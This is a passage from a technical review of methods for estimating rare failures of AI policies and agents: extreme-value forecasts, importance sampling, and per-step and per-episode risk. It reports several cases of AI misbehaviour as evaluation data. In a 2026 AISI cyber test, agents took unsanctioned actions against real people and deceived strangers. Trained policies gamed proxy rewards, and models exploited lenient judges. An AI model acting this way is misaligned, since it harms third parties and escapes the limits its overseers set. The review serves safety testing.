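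| Work | Source of randomness | Models | Rarest probability with a reference value | Main weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs | Five open models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer | About 1 in 10,000 | No check on smaller estimates |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | 1 in a billion | Errors up to a factor of about 16 with 128 samples |
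| Dorman and colleagues | Outputs | 8 million parameters | About 1 in a million | Tail estimates still changing as runs grew longer |
| Wu and Hilton | Prompts | One, two and four layers | 1 in a billion | Importance sampling returns zero if its search fails |
| Parulekar and Liu | Prompts | One, two and four layers | 1 in a billion | Errors vary widely between target tokens |

### Failures that the proposal never produces

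Importance sampling can be badly wrong while every diagnostic looks good. Suppose a trading policy can crash the market by placing a single enormous order or by placing thousands of small orders in quick succession, each with a probability of 0.5 in a million. The tester's proposal places the enormous order half the time but the burst of small orders only once in 100,000 outputs.

In 99 out of 100 tests of 1,000 outputs, the burst never appears, and the estimate is about 0.5 in a million, half the true rate. All the failures in the sample have about the same weight, so the effective number of failures is about as high as it could be. In the remaining test, a single burst with a weight of 0.05 raises the estimate to about 50 in a million, fifty times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate, but hardly any single estimate is close to it. If the proposal could never produce the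 burst, even the average would be wrong. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that you cannot tell from the weights in a sample whether the proposal covers failures that the sample doesn't contain.

Using several different proposals, especially ones designed by different people, reduces the risk of overlooking a type of failure. Drawing a fixed share of outputs from the policy under test also helps. If that share is a tenth, and the tester calculates weights against the whole mixture, no output can have a weight above 10. This limits how much an overlooked type of failure can raise the estimate on the rare occasions when it appears.

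The tester can find failures that the proposals don't produce only by sampling from the policy itself. If 10,000 of a test's 100,000 outputs come from the policy and none shows such a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate of these failures is 3 in 10,000. The tester might report a rate of one in a million for the failures that the proposals do produce, but the limit for all others would be 300 times as high.

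## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from a small test

Sampling measures the failure rate on the queries in a test. Deployment brings new queries, perhaps a million times as many, and a few of them may account for most of the risk. Suppose a policy fails once in 100,000 uses. If every query is equally risky, a tester who draws 10,000 outputs for each of 1,000 queries will see about 100 failures. If instead one query in 50,000 fails half the time and the rest never fail, the average rate is the same, but 98% of such tests contain no failures. The tester would have 10 million outputs without a failure and might report an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in 10 million, about 30 times below the true rate.

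One method is to measure how close each test query comes to failing and extrapolate from the closest ones. Anthropic developed it in 2025 and evaluated it on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test.

### How the forecast works

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source.

1. Draw $m$ test queries.
2. For each query, estimate $p$, the probability that one output to it is a failure. Anthropic calls this the *elicitation probability*.
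3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has −1.5, and 50% has 0.4.
4. Keep the ten highest scores. Estimate the share of all queries that score above the $i$-th highest as $i/(m+1)$. This share is the *survival* $S$.
5. Fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi + b$, through the ten points by least squares.
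6. For a deployment of $n$ queries, find the score that one query in $n$ exceeds and convert it back to a probability:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$$

The formula printed in Anthropic's paper has the sign of $b$ reversed. The paper also omits the rule for estimating $S$. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) infer the rule $i/(m+1)$ from one of the graphs in Anthropic's paper.

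The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel family, log-survival is close to a straight line at high scores. Anthropic expects this family by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, so the main support for the line is how well it fits data.

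Estimating $p$ for every query can take most of the computation. If the failure is one exact output, the model's token probabilities give $p$ directly. Otherwise the tester has to sample, and a query with no failures in its sample has no finite score. Importance sampling reduces the computation, and Angell and colleagues report that their estimates, combined with extreme value theory, accurately predict harm on unseen queries.

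### A worked forecast

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the ten riskiest fail 2%, 1%, 0.6%, 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2%, 0.15%, 0.12%, 0.1% and 0.09% of the time. Their scores run from −1.36 down to −1.95. The least-squares line has $a = -3.81$ and $b = -12.06$.

| Deployment queries | Forecast failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

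No test query fails more than 2% of the time, but the forecast is that a deployment of a million queries will include one that fails about half the time. The same line gives the share of queries whose failure rate exceeds any chosen threshold. Here, about one query in 700,000 would fail more than half the time.

The line also raises the expected number of failures. If the riskiest thousandth of queries all failed 2% of the time, like the worst one in the test, they would cause 20 failures in a million uses. According to the line, they would cause about 60.

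A forecast from ten points is sensitive to each of them. If the riskiest query had failed 5% of the time instead of 2%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 54% instead of 32%. Sampling noise also biases the forecast, because some queries reach the top ten by luck. The tester can reduce this bias by estimating $p$ again for the selected queries from a fresh batch of outputs.

### How accurate the forecasts were

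Anthropic's first set of experiments covered requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To reduce computation, most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of one revealing keyword in it, as a proxy for the probability of any harmful answer.

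The other experiments covered misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions with up to 100,000 different system prompts, which set the model's role. Each question offered an option that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

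| Forecast | Test queries | Deployment queries | Error, top-ten line | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful answer | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, harmful keyword | 100 to 1,000 | Up to 100,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned choice | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
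| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 100 to 1,000 | Up to 100,000 | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line beat the baseline throughout, but its errors are still large for a safety decision. For the worst harmful query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, while the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In the best-known result, Anthropic reports a higher share, with 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 within a factor of ten.

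The error for misaligned choices is small partly because, in many of those tests, some system prompt had already made the model more likely than not to pick the misaligned option, which left little to forecast. In the tests where none had, the average gap between the forecast and actual probability rose from 0.05 to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Anthropic sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked each answer for useful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

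The largest forecasts covered 500,000 queries, which the experimenters drew with replacement from a pool of 100,000. Anthropic expects the method to extend to billions of queries, since that takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But forecasting from 1,000 test queries to billions would span six orders of magnitude, while the experiments span three at most and do not cover users who change their queries in response to the model.

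### Why forecasts are usually too high

Schwarzer and Niekum find that part of the error would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight, because ten random scores never lie exactly where the formula puts them. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as a one-in-1,001 query, but its true rarity varies from test to test, averaging about one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. This makes a high score seem more common than it is, so the fitted scores rise too fast and the forecast comes out too high.

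When the tail is straight and ten points are fitted, the average excess depends only on the ratio of deployment size to test size. The excess is 0.79 times the tail's slope at a ratio of 10, 1.53 times at 100 and 2.26 times at 1,000, where the slope is how much the score rises when $n$ grows by a factor of 2.7. If the fitted slope is accurate, correcting for the excess would lower the worked example's forecast for 100,000 queries from 32% to about 18%.

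Anthropic's results are consistent with this. Its forecasts of the worst harmful query were too low only 34% of the time, and in a related experiment on automated red-teaming, the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. A tester can remove the average bias by estimating $S$ with a different formula, but the random error remains.

Curvature also adds error. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line at the far end, as they do for a normal distribution, and too low if they rise faster, as they do for a heavy-tailed distribution.

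### When a dangerous group of queries is missing

The most dangerous forecasting errors come from queries of a kind missing from the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual wording that makes the policy fail 90% of the time. About 90% of tests with 1,000 queries contain no such query, but a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten. The tester then fits the line to other queries, whose scores carry no information about how the policy handles the unusual wording.

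In the worked example, the forecast share of queries that fail more than half the time was one in 700,000. When the missing group is included, the actual share is at least one in 10,000, so the forecast is at least 70 times too low. Fitting a better curve would not help, because the same ten points fit a policy with the group and a policy without it. For all ten points to come from the group, the test would need well over 100,000 queries. If the test contains only one or two queries from the group, the fitted line can vary widely.

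Schwarzer and Niekum built two experiments in which the deployment usually contains a kind of prompt that the test lacks. In the *password game*, a language model has a secret password in its instructions and must never reveal it. Most prompts are moderately difficult attempts to extract the password, and a few are strings that a computer search optimized to extract it. The risk score comes from the probability that the model's next token is the password. In an earlier version of the paper, each test had 44 prompts and each simulated deployment had 891, with optimized strings making up 0.3% of the total. About 82% of the time, the deployment would include at least one optimized string and the test would include none.

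The other experiment uses a *gridworld*, an 8 × 8 board on which an agent must reach a goal. Most boards have no traps, and about one in 650 is full of them. The score is the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible route. In the earlier version, a test of 96 boards contained an average of 0.15 trapped boards, and a deployment of 1,920 boards contained about three.

Because no forecaster can infer the missing group from the other queries, Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead. They repeatedly split a large training set into a small test and a large deployment, forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. They then tested the model on passwords and boards it had not trained on.

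| | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared forecast error, forecast training | About 60 times | 14 times |
| Reduction in squared forecast error, training directly for safety or reward | Less than 6 times | Similar to forecast training |
| Same, after a further correction to each forecast | Not compared here | 52 times for forecast training, 26 times for direct training |

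A 60-fold reduction in squared error means the typical error shrank only about eightfold. In the password game, forecast training also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as direct safety training did, but it changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts less than a hundredth as much.

Training for forecast accuracy can make a model fail more often, because a model that always fails is easy to forecast. In one illustrative run from the earlier version, the forecast before training gave the model a 35% chance of revealing the password on the worst prompt, but the true figure was 93%. After training, both were about 98%. The main experiments avoid this by blocking any update that would raise a query's risk score.

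### Tails in real conversations

The password game and the gridworld have missing groups by design, so they cannot show how common the problem is in ordinary use. Schwarzer and Niekum also used WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt marked as toxic by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

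The earlier version of the paper reports results from larger samples, mostly in the opposite direction. For several scores based on Qwen3-0.6B or on the replies themselves, it used test sets of 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. The errors below are in the same slope units as before, and positive values mean the forecast was too high.

| Score | Average forecast error |
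|---|---|
| Toxicity of the reply | +2.46 |
| Length of the reply | +1.85 |
| How unexpected the reply is to the model, per token | +0.83 |
| Expected for a perfectly straight tail | +0.79 |
| Probability of an offensive first word | +0.35 |
| How unexpected the reply is to the model, in total | −0.66 |

Only the per-token score behaved as if it had a straight tail, and only its error moved towards the straight-tail value as the test grew from 1,000 to 25,000 conversations. The earlier version attributes most of the large positive errors to scores that flatten as they approach an upper limit while the line keeps rising. Forecasts for offensive first words were slightly too high in this experiment and too low in the newer one, which used smaller tests and only toxic prompts. A tester therefore cannot infer the direction of the error from another score or test size.

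### Changing the optimization strength

None of these experiments used a mildly optimized policy, so whether their results apply to one still needs testing. Stronger optimization can create a new group of failing queries. A reward model may score failures sensibly on almost every query but far too highly on a few unusual ones. Strong optimization makes failure on those few nearly certain, even though weak optimization hardly affects them.

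Consider a base policy that fails once in a million outputs on every query. On one query in 10,000, the reward model scores the failure 10 points above all other outputs, and everywhere else it gives the failure the same score as the rest. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of failure on the unusual queries by $\exp(10/\beta)$:

| $\beta$ | Failure rate, ordinary queries | Failure rate, unusual queries |
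|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a million | 0.015% |
| 1 | 1 in a million | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 99.8% |

At every setting, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of the unusual ones. The average KL divergence would not reveal the change either. At $\beta = 0.5$, the unusual queries have a divergence of about 14 nats each, but they add only 0.0014 nats to the average over all queries.

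The line can fail to hold after optimization even without a new group. A straight line in $\psi$ means that the share of queries with $-\log p$ below some level follows a power law in that level. If optimization made every query's failures ten times as likely, it would lower every $-\log p$ by 2.3, and the shifted power law would no longer be a straight line in $\psi$.

The amplification caps for quantilization and best-of-n limit this problem, because they hold for every query when the system optimizes each one separately. If the base policy is correctly forecast to fail on its worst query one time in 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer fails on its own worst query at most one time in 1,000. The cap for the KL-regularized optimum is often too high to help.

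To check whether a forecast survives a change in strength, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Choose at least three strengths: a weak one, the one planned for deployment and a stronger one. Record the KL divergence of each.
2. Estimate every query's failure probability at each strength, using the same queries throughout.
3. Fit the line on a small random subset, such as 1,000 queries, and compare its forecast with the highest scores among 10,000 or more held-out queries. Repeat with many random splits.
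4. Apply the line fitted at the weakest strength to the held-out queries at the stronger ones.
5. Read the ten riskiest queries at each strength.

If the line fitted at weak strengths predicts the stronger settings about as well as a refitted line does, the tail is stable over that range of KL. If the errors turn sharply negative at some strength, or a new kind of query dominates the top ten, the earlier fit no longer applies. The tester should then collect more queries of that kind and forecast the group separately, weighting it by its estimated share of real use. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the sample can miss rare groups. With 11,000 queries in total, the tester has a 95% chance of including a group only if it makes up at least one query in about 3,700.

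### When to extrapolate and when to count

Direct estimation often takes less sampling than it seems to. Measuring the probabilities in the worked example by plain sampling would take about 10,000 outputs for each of 1,000 queries, or 10 million in all. A tester could instead draw one output for each of 10 million fresh queries. The ten riskiest test queries alone imply about 50 failures per million uses, so the tester would expect to count at least several hundred failures. The tester could then estimate the average failure rate without any assumption about the tail, and the sample would include even groups as rare as one query in a million.

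Direct estimation is therefore the better choice when fresh queries are plentiful and the goal is to estimate how many failures to expect, but the queries must be varied. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the expected number of queries by a failure rate averaged over 90 prompts, with 9,000 outputs per model. That gives a clear figure for those prompts, but 90 prompts are too few to catch a rare group of queries.

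Extrapolation is more useful when realistic queries are scarce, or when each query's failure probability takes little compute to calculate. It can also forecast the failure probability of the worst query, which sampling one output per query cannot do. That forecast matters if one user can repeat a request, or an attacker can search for the prompt that works best.

A high forecast is a good reason to delay deployment and look at the riskiest queries. A low forecast is not enough to approve deployment, because it would also be low if the test missed a group of risky queries. To approve deployment, the tester needs an upper limit on the failure rate from direct sampling on fresh queries.

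## Failures over long sequences of actions

A chatbot's answer is a single draw from its policy, but an agent that trades shares or operates a computer may take a thousand actions before anyone looks at the result, and each action changes the situation for the next. A failure rate that looks tiny for one action can add up to a substantial chance of failure over an *episode*, the whole sequence of actions from the start of a task to its end. Similarly, a limit that looks strict for one action can be loose over an episode.

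### How small rates add up

If a policy fails on one step in 10,000 and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

Real steps depend on one another. A rate of one in 10,000 still means 0.1 failures per episode on average, but the share of episodes that fail depends on how those failures are spread:

| How the failures are spread | Episodes with at least one failure |
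|---|---|
| Never more than one per episode | 10% |
| Independently | 9.5% |
| Ten in every failing episode | 1% |
| All in one episode in 10,000, which fails at every step | 0.01% |

If one in 10,000 is the true average failure rate per action over whole 1,000-step episodes, dependence between actions can greatly lower the share of episodes that fail but can raise it only to 10%. The risk of a serious underestimate comes from sampling actions only at the start of episodes. Suppose the rate is one in 10,000 for the first 100 steps, then rises to one in 1,000 because the easy routes to the goal have run out or an early mistake has caused further problems. About 60% of episodes then fail, over six times what a tester would calculate from the early rate. It is worth measuring the rate at several points in an episode before estimating how many episodes fail.

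### Quantilizing once or at every step

The same compounding can weaken a limit on optimization that is applied at each step. Suppose a failure requires the same choice at each of 20 steps, and the base policy makes that choice half the time. The base policy then fails in one of every 1,048,576 episodes on average. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ is applied at every step and the proxy reward always ranks that choice first, the quantilizer drops the alternative each time, so every episode fails. A quantilizer that instead ranks whole episodes and draws one from the top half fails in at most two of every 1,048,576 episodes on average.

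In general, quantilizing at each of $T$ steps caps the amplification factor at $(1/q)^T$, against $1/q$ for quantilizing once.

Most failures won't reach the larger cap. If the failure is a single bad action whose base rate is the same at every step, regardless of what happened before, quantilizing every step only doubles that rate and roughly doubles the episode's failure rate. The failure rate can rise by a factor of a million only if the failure depends on 20 separate choices. If it depends on only five, the factor is at most 32. A reviewer can therefore ask how many steps a given disaster would take, although this is hard to know for a disaster nobody has thought of.

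Quantilizing whole episodes is harder in practice, because an agent in a real market can't run ten episodes and undo all but the best. It could instead draw 1,000 complete plans from the base policy, rank them in a simulator, and carry out one chosen at random from the top 500. Its failure rate is then at most twice that of a randomly drawn plan, even if the simulator is badly wrong. However, a plan fixed in advance works poorly when something unexpected happens, unless it includes rules for reacting.

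A designer who has to choose step by step can keep the same overall cap of 2 over 20 steps by setting $q = 0.966$, which discards only the worst 3.4% of actions at each step. Over 1,000 steps, $q$ would have to be 0.9993, which leaves very little optimization at any one step.

### What a KL figure refers to

For KL divergence, the corresponding rule is addition. The divergence of a whole episode is the sum of the divergences at its steps, each averaged over the situations $s_t$ that the optimized policy actually reaches:

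$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{episode}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The environment's randomness is the same under both policies, so it adds nothing to the divergence between them. A limit of 0.05 nats per step allows 50 nats over 1,000 steps. With 50 nats, the optimized policy could show in every episode any behaviour that the base policy shows in at least one episode in $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the limit excludes practically nothing. Limiting the whole episode to 1 nat would leave an average of 0.001 nats per step.

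Chi-squared divergence grows faster still. If it is 0.05 at every step regardless of what came before, one plus the divergence of the whole sequence grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, and the divergence reaches about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ after 1,000 steps. A chi-squared penalty on individual actions therefore can't replace a limit on the divergence over the whole episode.

Since the total depends so heavily on length, the unit of a reported figure matters. Consider an agent that writes 200 tokens for each action and takes 50 actions:

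| Figure | How to calculate it | Value for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| KL per token | Average over all the tokens that the policy writes | 0.001 nats |
| KL per step | Sum over the tokens of one action | 0.2 nats |
| KL per episode | Sum over all the actions | 10 nats |

Papers define KL divergence over a sequence of actions in different ways, sometimes under the same name. Kwa and colleagues define the KL divergence between two policies as an average over the states that a policy visits, but one objective they discuss uses the divergence between whole trajectories, which is 1,000 times as large for a 1,000-step episode. Laidlaw and colleagues write the usual language-model penalty as a weighted average over steps, with each step weighted slightly less than the one before. A reviewer given a single number should ask which definition it uses and how long the longest episode can be.

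### Similar actions, different situations

A policy can resemble the base policy at every step and still reach states that the base policy almost never reaches. For example, a base policy for insulin dosing might give a patient one unit too much or one unit too little at each step, with equal probability, and these errors might accumulate. An optimized version gives too little 55% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.005 nats per step, and someone watching a few dozen doses would be unlikely to notice a difference. After 1,000 steps, the optimized policy is 100 units short on average. The base policy falls that far short in fewer than one episode in 1,000, and the optimized policy in about half.

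Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. Their proxy reward put weight on the cost of insulin, and one policy learned to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. The two policies' actions looked alike, but the patients' typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

Their remedy is to compare where the policies go. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the share of its time that it spends in each state $s$ taking each action $a$:

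$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures gives a guarantee about true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the base policy's states and actions. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the optimized policy's gains over the base policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

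$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. At a divergence of 2, true reward could fall slightly despite the same proxy gain. They also prove that penalties on actions cannot give such a guarantee. For a very wide class of these penalties, they construct an environment in which a policy beats the base policy on the penalized objective but earns less true reward.

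When failures are rare, the guarantee can fail because the tester has to estimate the correlation $r$ from samples. Suppose ordinary true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, one step in a million is a disaster that loses 10,000 points, and the proxy scores disasters like any other step. The disasters raise the standard deviation of true reward to about 10 and cut $r$ from 0.8 to 0.08. A sample of 100,000 steps has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the tester would put 0.8 into the formula and get a guarantee that doesn't hold.

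### What the experiments with visited states measured

To estimate the divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the optimized policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and lowered the reward wherever that network found a large difference. They tested the method in four environments with many steps:

- In a traffic simulator, a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on total commuting time. Without a penalty, the cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could flow freely.
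- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- The third environment is the glucose simulator.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which every plant looks watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

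| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

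Comparing visited states helped in all four multi-step environments. In the glucose simulator it accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. In the tomato environment, nearly all of the improvement came from the switch to chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried comparing states without actions, and with that method KL did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic simulator. The fifth environment was a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, so comparing visited states is the same as comparing actions.

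Each figure in the table is the median of five training runs' average returns, not a failure rate. Suppose the best traffic policy blocked the on-ramps in one episode in 1,000 and behaved well otherwise. Its average return would fall by about 0.06 in the table's units, which is roughly the spread between training runs (0.05), so nobody would notice the drop.

In one entry, the median may hide a failed training run. With a KL penalty on states alone, the traffic policies had a respectable median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6. Four runs near the median and one near the unpenalized score would produce about that spread, which would mean that one training run in five failed outright.

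Kwa and colleagues object that the weakness they found is in KL divergence itself, so applying it to visited states doesn't remove the problem. The arithmetic is the same as for single outputs: with a limit of 1 nat, a state in which the base policy spends a millionth of its time could take up 9.5% of the optimized policy's time. Their proof for policies is narrower than their result for distributions of reward. It covers systems in which each action has a fixed result and the reward depends only on the final state. This includes writing text, where adding a token always gives the same longer text, but not a trading agent, because the market's response varies.

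Their objection does not apply to the chi-squared version, but that version uses occupancy measures, which measure the time spent in each state, and a severe failure may take a single step. If the base policy fails on one step in a million, it fails in about one 1,000-step episode in 1,000. A chi-squared limit of 1 on visited states allows failures on up to one step in 1,000 (ignoring discounting), so it would permit a policy that fails once in every episode.

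### Counting whole runs of real agents

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, tested whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs with seven models, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. The most serious sequence involved sustained deception of strangers. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

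Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5. The intervals below are exact binomial, calculated from the counts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 15% |
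| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All runs | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

Nobody compared the agents in these runs with a base policy or varied the strength of optimization, so the runs did not test mild optimization and the counts give no amplification factor. The counts also don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

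The counts are still good evidence on whether to measure failures per action or per run. AISI catalogued 19 separate unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. If these had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about 18 different runs, but they fell in 10. Because the failures clustered, converting a rate per action to a rate per run with the independence formula would have given a figure about three quarters too high. A rate per action also requires a judge who can recognise a bad action in isolation, and some steps in the worst sequence, such as looking up who maintains a software project, look harmless unless one knows what came next.

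Even whole runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents working on the same challenge found and used. The intervals in the table are therefore too narrow. If the 122 runs gave only as much information as 61 independent runs, the interval for all runs would widen to between 2.7% and 18%.

Asking a model about a risky step may not be a reliable substitute for letting it run for hours. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model into simulated copies of the evaluation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. They found similar results in other companies' models. A rate measured on one model also can't be assumed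 to hold for its successor. In simulations that AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Step, episode or lifetime

A per-step failure rate is appropriate when a grader can judge each action alone and one action does not set up the next, as with a system that approves refunds one at a time. It also takes the fewest episodes to estimate, since a single episode provides hundreds of observations. When a failure takes several actions, the episode is the smallest unit that contains the whole failure.

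An episode can also be too small a unit. If an agent keeps a memory, holds accounts or leaves files that it will find again, a plan can extend over many tasks. The natural unit is then the agent's lifetime, meaning everything one deployed copy does before someone resets it. The caps multiply across episodes just as they do across steps. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses one plan per episode can make a failure within a single episode at most 10 times as likely as it is under the base policy, but it could make a failure that needs the right plan in each of three episodes 1,000 times as likely.

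Whether a target is strict also depends on the unit. If a lifetime is 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each and steps are independent, a failure rate of one in 10,000 steps makes at least one failure practically certain. To hold the lifetime risk to 1%, the per-step rate must be about one in 10 million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million steps without a failure, or 30,000 full episodes. A tester who can run only a few hundred episodes can usually support a claim about episodes, but should not restate it as a claim about lifetimes.

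### Runs that stop early

Agent runs often end early. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert that revealed the problem, so the interrupted runs had fewer steps in which to fail than full runs.

Counting interrupted runs as successes makes the estimated failure rate too low. Suppose a tester plans 100 runs of 1,000 steps. Two fail in the first 500 steps, the tester then stops 50 of the others to stay within a computing budget, and four of the remaining 48 fail in the second half. Counting the 50 stopped runs as successes gives a failure rate of 6%. A better estimate multiplies the chances of getting through each half without failing, $\frac{98}{100} \times \frac{44}{48} = 0.90$, which gives a failure rate of about 10%. This works only if the interruptions were unrelated to risk. If a monitor halts the runs that look suspicious, those are the runs most likely to have failed, and the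 tester should report them separately or count them as failures.

Evaluators also stop whole tests early to save money. AISI offers a tool that keeps sampling where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. Stability is a poor reason to stop testing for a severe failure, because a count of zero stays stable until the first failure occurs. Testers should instead choose an upper limit on the failure rate beforehand and stop once they have enough evidence that the true rate is below it.

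### Costs that arrive after the end

A trading agent can end its episode with a profit and a huge borrowed position still open. If the market then moves against that position, neither the proxy nor the true reward includes the loss, because it comes after the episode ends. Discounting has a similar effect on late steps within an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the thousandth step has about 0.00004 times the weight of the first, so an occupancy penalty barely increases when a policy becomes dangerous only late in the episode.

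A tester can keep the simulation running after the agent stops, until open orders have settled and someone has read the agent's messages, and then grade the result. If that is impossible, the tester can inspect what the agent left behind, such as positions, accounts, files and changed permissions, and assign a penalty to each.

The other option is to count the dangerous act, whether or not harm follows. Because vigilant people stopped the worst attempts, counting only realized serious harm would have given AISI zero cases in 122 runs, while counting attempts gives 10. After the tests, AISI also had to work with GitHub, the code-hosting site the agents had used, to remove debris the runs had left behind.

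## Designing the experiments that have not been run

Several papers from 2026 cover part of what a direct test of mild optimization needs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports both the average cost and the cost of the worst episodes for agents trained under a limit on average cost. On one navigation task with a limit of 25 per episode, policies trained with CPO averaged 19 and those trained with TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 47. But in the worst 10% of episodes, CPO averaged 139 and TRPO-Lagrangian 110, so the method with the lower average cost had the worse tail. CPO also earned far less reward (2.9 against 25.7). Each method had three training runs of 100 episodes, so each run's tail figure depends on only ten episodes. None of the methods keeps the agent near a trusted base policy.

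In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) planted 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket, in a small model's fine-tuning data at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% each. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning against judges that sometimes accept such answers. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the first answer it exploited had the highest *exposure*, which is how often the model produces an answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. That part of the second design below no longer needs to be done. However, they trained without a KL penalty, and they did not test quantilizers or best-of-n or compare the results with a theoretical ceiling.

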